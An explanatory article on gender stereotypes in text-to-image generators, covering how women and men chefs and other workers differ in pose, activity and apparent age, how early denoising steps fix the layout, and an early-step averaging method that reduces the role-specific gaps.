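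| Cue | Woman chef | Man chef | Gap with job | Woman, no job | Man, no job | Gap without job | Role-specific gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head bent over the work | 30% | 70% | −40 | 4% | 4% | 0 | −40 |
| Smiling | 80% | 40% | +40 | 70% | 40% | +30 | +10 |
| Bare shoulders | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 0% | +60 | −60 |

The first two paired gaps are both 40 points, but they have different sources. Women smile more than men in these pictures whether or not they are chefs, so only 10 points of the smiling gap come from the job. The whole gap in head position appears only when the prompt says "chef".

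The third row shows why a reader needs both figures. Its role-specific gap is the largest in the table, even though the two chefs are dressed alike. The gap exists only because the chef's jacket removes a difference that was present in the plain portraits. Something similar happened in the real pictures, where the frequency of bare shoulders differed by about 60 points without a job and hardly at all with one.

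### Men at work, women on show

In all four generators' images, women were less likely than men to be performing a task or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. Men held the tools of the job, such as the hose, mop or gavel, and had more watches and glasses, which no prompt had mentioned. PixArt-Σ showed the man working more than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations, including most of those where women are the majority.

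Gaps in activity and head pose appeared only when the prompt named a job, not in the plain portraits. The activity result is partly built into the design, because someone in a portrait with no job has no task to perform. Head pose is better evidence, since people can look down in any picture. Adding prompts such as "a woman cooking dinner at home" would show whether the job matters or any activity has the same effect.

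The structural differences tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, with rank correlations between about −0.40 and −0.65. The correlation was statistically significant in three of the generators.

Age was the most consistent difference. In 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, the women looked younger than the men, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. A classifier estimated the ages, so some of the gap could come from a bias toward lower estimates for women. But that bias wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the job's pay in three of the generators. Women also looked younger in the plain portraits, so the job accounts for only part of the difference.

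The jobs with the largest structural gaps differed from one generator to another. Rank correlations between generators ranged from 0.04, which is practically no agreement, to 0.45. A developer who corrected the five worst jobs in FLUX.1 might therefore miss most of the five worst in another model.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Chakraborty and colleagues had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer the same questions about 800 of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures. In both models' answers, women were performing a task less often than men, but the gap was 6 points in Gemini's answers and 19 in Claude's. No people coded the images. The example pairs in the paper also look more one-sided than a typical pair, because the researchers chose the pair with the largest structural gap for each job shown.

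### The first few steps

Chakraborty and colleagues looked at each model's prediction of the finished picture at every denoising step to find out when the pictures of women and men start to differ. The difference in layout between the man and the woman reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of steps in three generators, and after about 25% in PixArt-Σ.

When the early steps of image generation followed "a man working as a chef" and the later steps followed "a woman working as a chef", the final picture kept most of the layout from the first prompt, and often the man too. In FLUX.1, the gender in the second prompt appeared in only half the pictures.

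This suggests a correction. At each early step, the sampler calculates what it would do for the man and what it would do for the woman, and takes the average:

early step = ½ × (prediction for "man") + ½ × (prediction for "woman")

After a set number of steps, between about a fifth and two fifths of the total, the model follows only the user's prompt. The images of the woman and the man start from the same layout, and the later steps add the requested person. The method needs no retraining and takes about 1.2 times as much computing.

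These are the results on new seeds, next to three alternatives:

| What changes | Role-specific structural gap removed | Pictures with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction in the prompt | 14–18% | 97–100% |
| Early steps follow "person" | 31–39% | 89–91% |
| Early steps follow one fixed gender | 37–45% | 76–82% |
| Early steps follow the average | 58–72% | 95–100% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, a reduction of 79 to 97%, but this is for a summary score in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Another correction method, Fair Diffusion, brought that score almost to zero on Stable Diffusion 2.0, even though the sum of the individual gaps rose to 129% of the original. In one pair of janitor pictures, the woman was now mopping while the man just stood. The 58 to 72% figure is safer because reversed stereotypes still count as gaps.

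Averaging also changed the men. The share of pictures showing women performing a task rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, while the share for men fell by 2 to 6 points. In one pair of pilots, both ended up posing. The differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13 to 28%, because the model adds those details later. Women also wore slightly more jewellery than before. Perceived skin tone changed in about half the pairs, which an audit of gender alone would have missed.

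### How far the method reaches

The correction requires access to the sampler, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed service. They can still run the audit without controlling the seed, by generating several hundred pictures of women chefs and several hundred of men chefs and comparing the averages. Without matched pairs, they need more pictures for the same precision. If the service rewrites prompts, the result combines the gender word's effect on the rewriter with its effect on the image model.

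None of the four generators is newer than 2024, and they agreed only weakly with one another, so the results may not hold for current models. The audit used one sentence template, one person per picture and American occupations. It covered only women and men. Averaging could include a third prompt for a non-binary person, but nobody has tested whether that would keep the requested appearance.

The most important limit concerns the cause. The experiment shows that "woman" changes the pose. It can't show why the model connects the two. Training photographs of smiling women chefs would produce this result, but so would raters who preferred smiling women during tuning. Finding the source requires changing one possible source at a time:

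| Possible source | A test that changes only this | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and captions | Train the same model again on altered data | The developer, or whoever compiles the data |
| Later tuning | Run the same seeds before and after tuning | The developer |
| Hidden prompt rewriting | Run the same prompts with and without it | The service, or the user of an open model |
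| Sampling | Change the settings or the early steps | Whoever runs the model |
| The user's words | Remove the adjectives from real prompts | The user |

### Who could change the picture

If the training data are responsible, adding more women may not be enough. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men chefs would still learn to draw women posing if most of the women in the photographs are posing. Developers would need to check what people in the photographs are doing, and then pay for new training. Outsiders can't even check the photographs unless the data are public.

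Tuning is easier to change, and responsibility for it is clearer, because the developer chooses the raters, the question and the reward model. In the experiment by Mannering and colleagues, people favored attractive faces less when ranking images by "image fidelity/quality" than by "aesthetic preference". The preference didn't disappear, so a better question helps, but the developer would still have to test the resulting reward model.

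A company can change a hidden instruction without retraining the model. Park and colleagues built a tool that has the system's own language model write a new instruction for each prompt, asking for variety only in traits the user left open. The tool reduced demographic skew and increased computation for Qwen-Image by about 5%, while scores on a standard test of whether pictures match their prompts barely fell. It targets who appears and what they look like, so the pictures might still show a woman chef posing.

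Anyone who runs the model can change how it samples, including a small company that hosts an open one. Even ordinary settings can matter. In FLUX.1, the structural gap grew when Chakraborty and colleagues made the sampler follow the prompt more strongly. But correcting a problem at this stage doesn't prove that it began there. Averaging the early steps would reduce the posing whether the model had learned it from photographs or from raters, so the people best placed to fix a stereotype may not be the ones who introduced it.

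Users can describe the work themselves, for example by asking for "a woman chef chopping onions at a stove". Wu and colleagues recommend naming objects because their models drew named objects about equally often for both genders. This is probably the quickest way to fix one picture, but it doesn't help the next user who types only "a woman chef". Users who want a woman shown at work also have to write a longer prompt, because someone who asks for a man chef is more likely to get the knife and the stove without mentioning them.
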